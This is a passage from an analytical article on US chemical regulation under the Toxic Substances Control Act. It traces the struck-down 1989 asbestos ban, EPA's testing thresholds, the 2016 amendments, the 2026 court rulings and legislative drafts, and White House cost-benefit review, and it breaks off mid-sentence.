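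Asbestos brakes illustrate why the missing comparison mattered. EPA calculated that banning asbestos friction products would save more than 102 lives. The industry claimed that better workplace controls could cut workers' exposure to asbestos from these products by up to 90 percent. If that was right, and if deaths fell in proportion to exposure, controls would save about 92 of the 102 lives and the ban only about ten more. Before subtracting the cost of the controls, each of those ten would cost about ten times the average for all 102. EPA might have had a good reply, since employers often ignore workplace rules, but it had no figures to support one.

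### The cost of each life saved

To judge whether the ban was worth its cost, Smith went through EPA's own figures product by product, without discounting the lives.

| Banned product | Lives saved in 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
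| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

He said that EPA's willingness to defend spending $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life showed that its economic review had been "meaningless". He added that judges should not decide what a life is worth, but that EPA had basically ignored costs.

The five groups in the table account for $408 million to $710 million of the total cost, but only about 39 of the lives saved. That leaves roughly $40 million to $90 million for everything else, including the brakes, so the brake ban must have cost less than $1 million per life. Smith called the brake ban EPA's most impressive work and said he would have been tempted to uphold it if the parties had disagreed only about these numbers. EPA would have had a much easier case to defend if it had banned asbestos brakes but not shingles.

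#### Discounting

Economists usually discount future dollars, counting them as worth less than present ones. EPA discounted only the rule's costs in some calculations, and both the costs and the lives saved in others. Smith held that EPA had to treat costs and lives saved alike, because discounting only one would skew the comparison.

He also held that EPA had started the clock at the wrong moment. It had discounted each life from the date of exposure to asbestos, though the illness might not appear for decades. At the 3 percent rate EPA used, a death 20 years after exposure should count as

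1 ÷ 1.03²⁰ ≈ 0.55

of a death today, and one 40 years after exposure as only 0.31. The logic is consistent, but it makes any slow-acting danger look smaller. A regulator who prevents forty deaths from mesothelioma in 40 years' time gets credit for about twelve.

#### Unquantified benefits

EPA's calculations covered only the years up to 2000. It listed lives saved after that as "unquantified benefits", then relied on them to justify bans that looked too expensive, such as the one on pipe. Smith wrote that unquantified benefits could tip the balance in a close case but were not a "trump card". He accepted that an agency could mention benefits it still couldn't measure after its best attempt, but EPA had created most of the gap itself by choosing so short a period. A worker who was twenty when the court ruled would still face danger for more than thirty years after 2000.

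This criticism is fair, and it implies that EPA had understated its own case. But Smith's distinction does little to help an agency facing a danger that really can't be measured. The agency may mention unmeasured benefits, but it can rely on them only if the measured benefits already come close to the cost.

#### Substitutes

EPA had declined to assess the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos, arguing that it should not delay action on a serious and well-understood risk until it had measured the risks of every replacement. Smith answered that "a death is a death", whichever product causes it.

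He was concerned about the dangers of replacing asbestos in brakes and water pipes. A study EPA had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers found that substitutes for many friction products would not soon be available and that their safety was unclear. The main problem was replacement parts for older cars, whose brakes had been designed around asbestos. If the new parts worked less well, more people might die in crashes. For water pipes, the most likely substitute was PVC, made from vinyl chloride, a known carcinogen. EPA conceded that making PVC pipe might carry the same individual cancer risk as making asbestos pipe. In a separate proceeding, it had estimated that PVC plants might cause up to twenty deaths a year.

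The court did not require EPA to seek out and test every substitute, but once an opponent produced credible evidence that a likely substitute was dangerous, EPA had to compare it with asbestos. This gave the industry a lighter burden than the agency. The ban had not yet reached brakes, so nobody had counted any highway deaths caused by it, but EPA still had to respond to a credible prediction of such deaths. Its failure to do so was one reason the court struck down the brake ban.

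The judges also faulted EPA for introducing a new method after the hearings closed, when nobody outside the agency had a chance to challenge the results. EPA had estimated some exposures from measurements of similar activities. These estimates raised the predicted benefits of the whole rule by more than a third and accounted for almost 80 percent of the predicted benefits for gaskets.

### Plenty of documented harm

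A documented-harm standard would not have stopped this ban. EPA had decades of recorded deaths and more than a hundred studies, and the court agreed that asbestos was toxic. The ban failed because EPA lacked evidence about alternative rules and about substitute products that people had not yet adopted, and more records of asbestos deaths could not have filled those gaps.

The court upheld the parts of the rule that banned products companies had already stopped making in the United States by July 1989, and all future uses of asbestos, including ones nobody had invented. The manufacturers objected that EPA could not estimate the costs and benefits of banning an unknown product. Smith saw some merit in this but upheld the ban because Congress had allowed EPA to act on a chemical that "will present" a risk. The court therefore let EPA ban products that had never hurt anyone, even though it had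 struck down the ban on products that had. The difference makes sense because nobody was earning money from the future products and EPA already knew what asbestos did to people.

After the ruling, the EPA ban covered only new uses and five existing products: flooring felt, rollboard, and corrugated, commercial and specialty paper. Companies gradually abandoned many other asbestos products but could bring them back without review until April 2019, when EPA (2019) issued a rule to close what it called a "30-year-old loophole".

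### Who was at fault

*Corrosion Proof Fittings* can be read as sensible enforcement of a balance that Congress had written into the law. Congress had told EPA to consider costs, substitutes and lighter remedies, and EPA had given all three too little attention. Some of the bans were very poor value. The court sent the rule back for more work instead of forbidding a ban. Most new cars already had asbestos-free brakes, and Smith said he might have upheld a ban on asbestos brakes in new cars if EPA had properly considered the alternatives.

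The judges, however, arguably made the Act stricter than Congress had. The phrase "least burdensome" does not obviously require a separate calculation of costs and benefits for every remedy. Smith conceded that Congress had not called for "an exhaustive, full-scale cost-benefit analysis", but he came close to requiring one. He also left agencies little room to rule out an obviously inadequate remedy by argument alone. An agency should be able to conclude without a statistical model, for example, that a label on a water main will not protect a worker who saws through it forty years later.

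Rothschild places most of the blame on EPA and the White House. She argues that EPA could have justified the ban even under a cost-benefit test. Its officials left out risks to the general population, excluded some known illnesses and assumed that masks and other protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure, against the judgment of many of the agency's own experts. They then refused to put a dollar value on the deaths they did count, though she says the standard methods of the time would have shown that the benefits exceeded the costs. She considers it a myth that the court made EPA's task impossible.

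Her argument is convincing on costs. EPA's narrow assumptions and short time period made the ban look worse than it was. But counting more lives would not have met the court's other objection. Even if the ban would have saved two thousand lives instead of two hundred, EPA would still have needed to show how many of them stricter workplace rules would have saved. It could have done that analysis in the 1990s, at least for brakes and gaskets, but decided not to.

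### Twenty-five years without a ban

EPA officials at first told Congress that the asbestos ban was "not a dead issue". By 1994 they were testifying that the court had set an unrealistically high standard of evidence, and that no cost-benefit analysis could satisfy its version of the least-burdensome requirement. They told the Government Accountability Office that EPA would most likely not attempt comprehensive bans or restrictions under section 6 again. According to Rothschild, it never did under the original Act, though tens of thousands of chemicals had been on the market since before 1976 with no safety testing required.

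A court ruling on one chemical therefore affected all the others, mostly because of how EPA responded. The Act still gave EPA the power it had used to ban CFC sprays in 1978. Officials stopped using that power because they expected to lose in court, and finding out would have taken another decade of work. Such a retreat is hard to document, since there are no court cases about rules that an agency never proposed.

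States filled part of the gap in federal regulation. By the 2010s they had more than 1,100 laws on harmful chemicals, and manufacturers often changed a product everywhere to satisfy the strictest state. When Maine restricted the plastics chemical BPA in children's products, for example, the toymaker Hasbro took it out of all its toys. Chemical companies began to want a single federal standard, which gave Republicans in Congress a reason to negotiate.

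### The 2016 amendments

Congress amended the Act in June 2016 with support from both parties. The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act deleted the least-burdensome requirement from section 6, split the old balancing test into two stages, and strengthened EPA's powers over testing and new chemicals.

In the first stage, called risk evaluation, EPA decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and it may not consider "costs or other nonrisk factors". In the second, risk management, it must restrict the chemical to the extent necessary to remove that risk. It still has to consider the costs and benefits of its rule and of at least one main alternative, but it no longer has to prove that every less burdensome remedy would fail. If two remedies would remove the risk, EPA may choose the more expensive one if it has a good reason.

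According to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026), EPA found in May 2026 that 1,2-dichloroethane, which manufacturers use to make vinyl chloride, presents an unreasonable risk to workers in 15 of its uses. EPA did not consider what a restriction would cost when it made that finding, as the original Act would have required.

In exchange, Democrats accepted limits on state laws. If EPA evaluates a chemical and finds no unreasonable risk, states generally may not restrict it either. Rothschild thinks this was a bad bargain. Democrats' top priority had been to remove costs from the risk finding, because they believed cost-benefit analysis had doomed the asbestos ban. But a risk evaluation depends on many of the same judgments that had weakened EPA's case in 1989, such as which people to count and whether to assume that workers wear protective equipment. She says EPA under the first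 Trump administration used those judgments to avoid finding risks, which could then prevent states from acting too.

### Methylene chloride and the new wording

EPA lost the first big test of the amended section in the Fifth Circuit. The agency's May 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and strictly limited the other 13. On September 15, 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the court threw out both the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk it was based on (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*).

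Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, describes the court's three main objections. EPA had made a single finding of risk for the whole chemical, when it should have made one for each use. It had assumed that workers do not wear protective equipment, which the court found conflicted with past practice and OSHA's standards. The judges also read "to the extent necessary" as a limit on how strict a rule could be, and doubted that EPA had shown why it had to set a limit of 2 parts per million over an eight-hour day when OSHA allowed 25.

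EPA had already told the court in May 2025 that it would no longer defend two of its legal positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). The agency has since worked to narrow its own procedures. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes a proposal that would let EPA exclude some uses and exposures from its risk evaluations.

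*East Fork* restores part of what Congress removed in 2016. EPA must show for each use that the risk is unreasonable and that the restriction goes no further than necessary, although it does not have to work up a list of remedies. Congress also kept substantial evidence review for these rules. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) concludes that EPA cannot play down or dismiss evidence in the record without a robust justification, which is close to what Smith told the agency about brakes and pipes in 1991. The treatment of protective equipment shows how little discretion this leaves EPA. In 1989 the agency undercounted deaths because it assumed that workers would be protected. When it assumed the opposite for methylene chloride, a court found that it lacked the evidence.

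### The second asbestos ban

Under the amended Act, EPA tried again to ban asbestos. In a rule published on March 28, EPA (2024) prohibited the manufacture, import, processing, sale and commercial use of chrysotile, or white asbestos. By then only a few uses remained, including brake parts, gaskets and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. The rule phases them out over months to years, depending on the use.

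Chemical industry associations argued that the ban went too far. The United Steelworkers union wanted interim protection for more workers, and public health groups and firefighters' unions wanted EPA to ban other types and uses of asbestos. The cases ended up in the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the first ban.

On June 16, 2025, under a new administration, EPA asked the court to pause the case for six months so that it could reconsider parts of the rule. It withdrew the request on July 7 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *EPA Withdraws Motion to Hold Asbestos Case in Abeyance*). An EPA official told the court that the agency would instead explore whether guidance could clarify the rule, especially its workplace protections (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*).

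Inside EPA's *Seeing High TSCA Bar, Industry Renews Call For Asbestos Rule Vacatur* (2025) reports that the industry associations accused EPA of going beyond what was "necessary" and of failing to defer to other agencies. The White House had also argued in the 1980s that EPA should defer to other agencies.

On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) without ruling on either argument, because none of the challengers had proved standing, the right to bring a case. To have standing, a party must show an actual or imminent injury that the court could remedy. The industry associations had said almost nothing about which of their members the rule would hurt. The ban therefore remains in force, and Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that it is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to outlast an appeal. But the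 judges expressly declined to discuss what *East Fork* would mean for future challenges. Congressional committees have also drafted further changes to the Act, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*.

In this case, something close to a documented-harm standard applied to the people who wanted a stricter rule. One of the firefighters' unions cited federal data showing that firefighters develop mesothelioma at twice the rate of the general population. By Gelman's account, the court dismissed the union's claim of increased risk as vague conjecture because the harm was not "certainly impending". A company can usually meet that test if it makes the effort, since it can name a plant and say what the rule will cost, but a firefighter who has breathed asbestos may not know for thirty years whether it did any damage.

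## Needing evidence of risk before tests can be ordered

The original Toxic Substances Control Act required EPA to gather evidence about a chemical before it could order anyone to test it. EPA had more than a hundred studies of how asbestos affects people, but few or none for most other industrial chemicals.

Congress had meant companies to produce the data. The Act declared that this "should be the responsibility of those who manufacture and those who process" chemicals. But section 4 did not simply tell every manufacturer to run tests. EPA had to require them by rule, after finding that existing data were too thin to predict a chemical's effects and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. It also had to make one of two further findings:

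- a risk finding, that the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk to people's health or to the environment; or
- an exposure finding, that companies make the chemical in substantial quantities, and that either substantial quantities reach the environment or people have significant or substantial exposure to it.

If nobody had tested a chemical, EPA might have no grounds for suspecting it was harmful, and without those grounds it could not require testing. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, called this a "classic Catch-22" in testimony on the Act. EPA could avoid this problem by making the exposure finding, which required no evidence of harm, but it often lacked exposure data too. Its power to order tests therefore depended heavily on how much suspicion "may" required and how much exposure counted as "substantial".

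### How much suspicion is enough

One test case concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA), a liquid that factories use up completely in making metal soaps and other industrial products. Consumers never encountered it, but about 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year, and EPA worried that they might get it on their skin. In 1986 the agency ordered animal tests for organ damage and harm to fetuses. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, sued, arguing that EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more probable than not.

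Chief Judge Patricia Wald of the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (Wald, 1988). She pointed out that EPA could restrict a chemical under section 6 only if it "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk, and that Congress had deliberately set a lower bar for testing. If the testing standard, "may present," meant a probability above 50 percent, a restriction would need even more certainty, and nothing in the Act suggested such a high standard. A House committee had also observed that if EPA could already establish the risk, it should be regulating the chemical instead of testing it.

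The same committee had ruled out findings based on "mere conjecture or speculation". Wald let EPA set the threshold anywhere between speculation and a 50 percent probability. EPA required a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting that people were exposed to the chemical and that it was toxic enough, at that level of exposure, to present an unreasonable risk.

EPA met this standard with fairly modest evidence. It offered no direct proof that any worker had touched EHA, but inferred contact from the number of workers, the varying practices at roughly 100 processing plants, and the lack of a federal rule requiring gloves. Wald also treated the association's own survey as evidence for EPA. The association had commissioned it to show that workers wore gloves, but a quarter of the companies that replied reported occasional skin contact, and 8 percent did not tell their employees to wear gloves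 at all.

The evidence of toxicity came from animal studies, some of which EPA considered flawed, and from EHA's resemblance to valproic acid, which was known to harm embryos. In one study, 71.1 percent of the animals given a large dose showed fetal toxicity, compared with 4.4 percent of those given none. The animals in the main studies had received 10 to 30 times the dose EPA expected a worker to get in a spill. In *Gulf South*, the Fifth Circuit had refused to let the Consumer Product Safety Commission base an exact cancer estimate on rats that had breathed far more formaldehyde than any homeowner. Wald accepted a similar inference from high doses to low ones because EPA wanted only to find out more. If high-dose studies were not enough, she wrote, EPA could not react to a potential danger until it paid for realistic studies or a private researcher happened to publish some.

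The Third Circuit had said earlier that year, in a passage Wald quoted, that EPA's task was to produce substantial evidence of "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty". Uncertainty therefore helps justify testing a chemical, even though it weakens the case for restricting it.

Wald's ruling relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, so she held only that EPA's reading was permissible and declined to say whether the industry's was too. Since *Loper Bright*, a court facing a new statute with the same wording would have to choose the better reading itself. EPA would still have a good chance of winning, because Wald's argument from the structure of the Act does not depend on deference.

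### How much exposure is substantial

Cumene, a petrochemical used to make phenol and acetone, was a test case for the exposure finding. Companies produced about 3.3 billion pounds of it in 1984. EPA originally proposed tests on grounds of both risk and exposure, but it dropped the risk finding after the industry submitted negative test results and raised doubts about a study EPA had relied on. The final rule of 1988 rested on exposure alone. EPA estimated that cumene plants released three million pounds a year into the air, that about 13.5 million people lived nearby, and that 700 to 800 workers were exposed.

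The association sued again, this time in the Fifth Circuit, and offered its own estimate of about 844,000 pounds a year. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Garwood (1990) accepted EPA's figure as a reasonable ballpark estimate, noting that words like "may" and "substantial" did not require precision. The association also argued that exposure should count as substantial only if it could realistically cause harm, assuming the chemical was highly toxic. Garwood thought this argument had "at least a surface plausibility" but did not require EPA to adopt it. The exposure finding did not mention toxicity, and nobody had established how toxic an untested chemical might be.

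EPA nevertheless lost because it had never explained what "substantial" meant. In 1981 it had said it would decide case by case until it had more experience, and nine years later it still had no public criteria. Its lawyers proposed a definition during the lawsuit, based on the number of people exposed, but the judges would not uphold the rule on grounds the agency had not given when issuing it. They sent the rule back for an explanation but left it in force, since the first round of tests was doubtless finished.

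Both courts read the law generously, so their rulings probably don't explain why EPA ordered so few tests. The time each rule took was a bigger obstacle. A federal committee recommended testing EHA in May 1984, and the last results arrived in June 1988. The same committee recommended testing cumene in November 1984, and EPA was still defending its rule in 1990. Each rule required a proposal, public comments, a hearing if anyone wanted one, and a record that could survive substantial evidence review.

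### Fewer than 200 chemicals in 62,000

About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when EPA began reviewing them in 1979, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. By 2005 EPA had used its power to require tests on fewer than 200 of them. Companies had signed agreements to test about 60 chemicals, and EPA had internally reviewed about 2 percent of the original 62,000.

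Many chemicals used in large amounts also lacked safety data. In 1998 EPA looked for six basic kinds of data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported at more than a million pounds a year. It found all six for about 7 percent of them and none for 43 percent, or more than 1,200 chemicals.

In *Chemical Regulation*, GAO testimony to a Senate committee, Stephenson (2006) attributed the low number of tests to the cost and delay of obtaining data, which fell on EPA instead of the companies. The agency could demand existing studies and exposure figures under section 8 of the Act, but it first had to write a rule to do so, which could take months or years. EPA could start on a second rule, ordering tests, only after that.

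The law also gave companies a reason not to look for problems. According to GAO, a company had to tell EPA immediately if its tests showed signs that a chemical posed a substantial risk, so a company that ran no tests had nothing to report. Companies generally did not have to submit favorable results, though EPA's scientists would have found them useful.

From 1998 EPA tried to get around the problem by asking companies to volunteer basic data on about 2,800 high-volume chemicals. Companies sponsored most of them, but about 300 had no sponsor. The program also did not change the standard for restricting a chemical, so if the data suggested a hazard, EPA still had to show an unreasonable risk.

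### New chemicals before 2016

Section 5 of the Act covered chemicals not yet on the market. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it began manufacturing one and submit any test data it already had, but it did not have to produce new data. Only about 15 percent of the notices included health or safety data, and EPA estimated that most contained no test data at all.

When a new chemical lacked test data, EPA used computer models that compared its structure with those of chemicals scientists had already tested. The agency believed that the models, which made cautious assumptions, were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger. In a 2001 study of polymers by the manufacturer PPG Industries, the predictions were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for effects on algae growth.

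The models were often enough to make a company change its plans. By 2005 companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals, and EPA's reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of them, or 11 percent. EPA ordered workplace controls or later testing for over 1,200. Companies withdrew another 1,600 or so, sometimes after officials warned them that controls were coming. An EPA official told GAO that companies often doubted they would earn back the cost of testing, which could take over a year and run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

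Over the same period, EPA used section 6 to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. The contrast is partly due to the weaker proof that section 5 required, since EPA could limit a new chemical for which it had too little data if the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. But "may present" was also the standard for testing existing chemicals, where EPA achieved little. Timing probably explains much of the difference, because a company waiting to launch a product loses money while EPA asks for data, whereas a company already selling the product loses nothing until EPA finishes its rule.

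### What Congress changed in 2016

The 2016 amendments let EPA require tests when it needs the data to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one, without first finding that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. It can now do this by issuing an order, which is much quicker than writing a rule. EPA must still justify each order on the public record, which it failed to do for the 1,1,2-trichloroethane tests.

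The change to section 5 was at least as important. Under the original Act, a company could start manufacturing when the 90 days ended if EPA had not acted. Now EPA must make a finding on every new chemical before anyone can sell it. If the agency has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, it must issue an order limiting the chemical until the company supplies more. Missing data therefore counts against the seller of a new chemical, though less strictly than under Europe's "no data, no market" rule.

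The reform made reviews slower. EPA used to screen the notices and fully review only about 20 percent of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) reports that the deadline stayed at 90 days even though, by EPA's account, the duty to rule on every chemical greatly increased the workload. EPA has acknowledged delays.

EPA was also short of money. The amendments let it charge companies fees to cover up to a quarter of certain costs. EPA estimated those costs at $80.2 million a year in 2018 and $146.8 million in 2024. It expected to collect about $20 million a year in fees, but from 2019 to 2024 it collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million in every year except 2021, when a batch of new risk evaluations brought in $28.6 million. In 2024 EPA raised the standard fee for a new-chemical notice from $16,000 to $37,000.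 The Congressional Research Service cautions that extra funding may not speed up the more complicated reviews.

Manufacturers have a reasonable complaint about these delays. If a new chemical is less toxic than the one it would replace, every month of review prolongs the use of the more dangerous product. Higher fees could have a similar effect, and EPA concedes that it generally receives fewer notices when fees rise.

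### The House draft of 2026

EPA's power to collect fees was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and some members of Congress used the decision on whether to renew it to propose changes to the rest of the Act. The broadest proposal was the U.S. House of Representatives' *To amend the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), a discussion draft dated January 14. It would let EPA act on the risk from a new chemical only if "it is more likely than not such unreasonable risk will occur". The table shows how the draft would change section 5.

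| EPA's finding on a new chemical | Result under current law | Change in the House draft |
|---|---|---|
| It presents an unreasonable risk | EPA must restrict or ban it | The risk must also be more likely than not to occur |
| EPA has too little information to evaluate it | EPA must limit it until data arrive | Lack of information would no longer justify an order by itself |
| It may present an unreasonable risk, and information is lacking | EPA must limit it until data arrive | The risk must also be more likely than not to occur, and EPA "may" act instead of "shall" |
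| Companies will make it in substantial quantities, with substantial release or exposure | EPA must limit it until data arrive | Information must also be lacking, and EPA "may" act instead of "shall" |
| It is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company may start production | EPA would consider only the uses the company identified |

Suppose a company wants to sell a new, untested solvent whose structure resembles that of a chemical known to cause birth defects. Judging from similar chemicals, EPA's scientists think there is a 20 percent chance that the solvent causes birth defects too, in which case it would harm 1,000 children.

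A 20 percent chance is well above the theoretical, so the solvent "may present" an unreasonable risk, and under current law EPA must limit it until the company provides data. It fails a more-likely-than-not test, because 20 percent is less than 50. Yet the expected harm is

0.20 × 1,000 = 200 children.

A different chemical with a 60 percent chance of harming ten children would meet the standard, assuming EPA considered that harm unreasonable, although the expected number of children harmed is only six. Judge Wright's formula in *Ethyl* would rank the two chemicals in the opposite order, because it lets a more serious harm make up for a lower probability.

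If companies submitted 100 solvents like the first one, about 20 would cause birth defects, but EPA could not hold back any of the 100 on suspicion alone. Testing all of them at $300,000 each would cost $30 million, or $1.5 million for each harmful solvent identified. EPA might still hold back some through the exposure finding, but only if companies planned to make them in substantial quantities and enough would reach people or the environment.

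A court might read the draft's new words less strictly, as requiring only that an unreasonable risk probably exists. EPA could then argue that a one-in-five chance of widespread birth defects is already an unreasonable risk. Justice Stevens drew the same distinction between a probable risk and a probable injury in the Benzene case. However, "will occur" suggests the injury itself, since a risk strictly speaking exists rather than occurs, and after *Loper Bright* EPA could not count on a court to prefer the less strict reading.

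The draft would keep "may present" as a ground for ordering tests under section 4. But it would narrow the exposure finding by requiring both a substantial release into the environment and significant or substantial human exposure, where either is now enough. A chemical that workers handled every day but that never left the factory would no longer qualify. To order tests for one of its own reviews, EPA would have to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary.

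For chemicals already on sale, the House draft would limit risk evaluations to hazards and exposures "more likely than not to result in an unreasonable risk". It would also forbid EPA to assume that employers break workplace safety rules. The agency later lost on this issue in *East Fork*, a case about methylene chloride. Another clause would let EPA exempt a new chemical if a regulator in another member country of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had approved it for the same use. EPA would have to presume that the approved use was safe unless evidence showed otherwise.

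### The Senate draft and the end of the 2026 debate

The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works released a narrower draft on February 26. According to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Wiley Rein, this draft focused on changing the review of new chemicals and made no significant changes to the evaluation of existing ones. Both drafts would have renewed the fees for about ten years.

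Karyn Schmidt, a lawyer who has represented trade associations, summarized the two sides in the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026). Industry wanted predictable and timely reviews of new chemicals, which she connected to American competitiveness and secure supply chains. Some environmental groups replied that EPA was in the early stages of carrying out the 2016 amendments and that courts had only begun to interpret them. The Environmental Defense Fund's older complaint is also relevant to the House draft. In 2016, Congress loosened the circular requirement that EPA have evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would provide such evidence. That requirement will tighten again, this time for new chemicals, if EPA needs evidence that a risk is probable before it can hold back an untested one.

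Industry has good evidence of delay, but raising the standard of proof is an odd remedy for it. EPA would still have to rule on every notice within 90 days and would also have to judge whether each suspected risk was more likely than not, usually without test data. Reviews might well get faster, but mainly because EPA would have fewer grounds for stopping a chemical. Hiring more staff or requiring companies to submit basic test results with their notices would address the delay more directly.

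Congress did neither before the deadline. On September 2, 2026, President Trump signed a temporary spending law that extended EPA's fee authority to December 11. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that Congress chose to postpone amendments to the Act as the midterm elections approached. Democrats then won both houses for the Congress that begins in January 2027. *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) says that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees because they bring in revenue, but will probably not make more substantive changes to the Act.

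## Cost-benefit review of harms with no track record

After an agency meets its statute's threshold, White House reviewers must still approve most of its important rules, and they ask whether the benefits justify the costs. The statute may require only a probable or even a possible risk, but the reviewers want dollar figures wherever an agency can supply them, and it is very hard to put a dollar value on a harm that has never happened.

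### How the review works

President Ronald Reagan made this kind of review routine in 1981 with an order requiring that a rule's benefits "outweigh" its costs. President Bill Clinton replaced it with *Executive Order 12866* (1993), which still governs. Under Clinton's order, agencies must make a "reasoned determination" that the benefits "justify" the costs, while recognizing that some of each are difficult to quantify. They must also impose "the least burden on society" needed to achieve their purpose. This requirement resembles the old wording of the Toxic Substances Control Act, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

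The reviewers work in the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small part of OMB. They see only "significant" rules. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or materially harm a sector, jobs, public health or the environment. It is also significant if it interferes with another agency's work, changes the budget for grants or benefits, or raises "novel legal or policy issues". According to a Transportation Department guide, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a rule's benefits count towards the $100 million as well as its costs. Most rules on a new technology would qualify for novelty alone.

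For any significant rule, the agency sends OIRA the draft, an explanation of why the rule is necessary, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For rules in the $100 million class, it must also quantify those costs and benefits as far as feasible and explain why it prefers the rule to the reasonable alternatives. OIRA then has 90 days to review the draft, during which the agency may not publish the rule. OMB's director can extend the review once by 30 days, and the agency's head can extend it further. OIRA can return the draft with a written explanation, and if OIRA and the agency cannot agree, the President or Vice President decides.

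The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* notes that OIRA also reviews rules informally. An agency can therefore weaken or abandon a rule before the formal review begins.

Independent agencies, whose leaders are supposed to be insulated from the President, were exempt for decades. They include the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. President Donald Trump ended most of that exemption in February 2025.

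### Circular A-4 and its two versions

In February 2003, OMB's *Draft Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulation* (2003) asked the public how agencies should analyze "emerging risks" and homeland security rules. That September, OMB issued Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on how to analyze rules. In a covering memo, OMB called for formal probability analysis of any rule with an economic impact above $1 billion and warned that reviewers might return a rule whose analysis fell short.

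Under the 2003 circular, if unquantified benefits are likely to be important, an agency should run a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis, which means working out how large the benefits would have to be to equal the rule's costs. If the science is too uncertain to support probabilities, the agency may describe several scenarios without saying how likely each one is. The circular never tells agencies to value an unmeasured benefit at zero. An agency regulating an unprecedented danger can follow this guidance, but it has the difficulty that its analysis discusses the benefits in words and gives the costs as a total.

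President Joe Biden's administration rewrote the guidance in OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), which listed reasons why a benefit might be hard to measure, such as science that has not advanced far enough or a necessary experiment that would be unethical. OMB distinguished such effects from "uncertain" ones, for which analysts know something about the probability or the possible outcomes, though it recognized that an effect can be both. It also warned that when important effects have not been given a monetary value, the policy with the largest monetized net benefit is not necessarily the best.

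While OMB was drafting the revision, LawAI (2023), a legal research group, asked it to make clear that "important" effects include catastrophic and existential threats, even very unlikely ones. The group cited research showing that people often underestimate rare disasters.

Other changes were the most disputed. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB set the default discount rate at 2 percent, let agencies give more weight to gains for poorer people, and recommended counting effects outside the United States. In *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, Dudley (2025), who had run OIRA under President George W. Bush, objected that the draft steered analysts towards the Biden administration's policy preferences.

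The discount rate greatly affects the present value of distant harms but hardly affects that of a disaster that might come next year. The 2003 circular uses rates of 3 and 7 percent. A $500 billion loss 50 years from now is worth about $186 billion today at 2 percent, $114 billion at 3 percent and $17 billion at 7 percent.

On January 31, 2025, Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. The document, which is meant to standardize analysis, had now changed twice in fifteen months. Cordes (2026), an economist who was one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, recounts the revision and its withdrawal. Break-even analysis remained available because the 2003 version also includes it.

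### Ten old rules for each new one

The same order, EO 14192 (Federal Register, 2025), added a second test that does not account for benefits. An agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. In fiscal year 2025, the total cost of each agency's new rules, minus savings from repeals, also had to be "significantly less than zero." For later years, OMB's director gives each agency a cost allowance, which may be negative.

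OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) says that agencies must still weigh benefits under Clinton's order. But benefits do not count towards the cap. If a safety rule costs companies $1 billion and saves patients $5 billion in medical bills, it normally counts towards the cap as a $1 billion cost, because agencies have traditionally classed medical savings as benefits.

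The ten-for-one requirement is particularly hard to meet for regulators of a new technology, who may have no old rules to repeal. OMB softens this a little by counting a cabinet department as a single agency, so one of its bureaus can use another's repeals. OMB can also approve transfers between agencies.

The order has not stopped agencies from regulating. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favors deregulation, reports 59 significant deregulatory actions and 28 significant regulatory ones in *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026). That ratio is only about two to one, but agencies can also count minor repeals toward the ten required for each new rule.

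### How an unrecorded harm drops out

An ordinary safety rule shows what the reviewers expect. Suppose that an unguarded machine kills 40 workers a year and that a guard would prevent half of the deaths. Agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million, based largely on the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. The benefit is then

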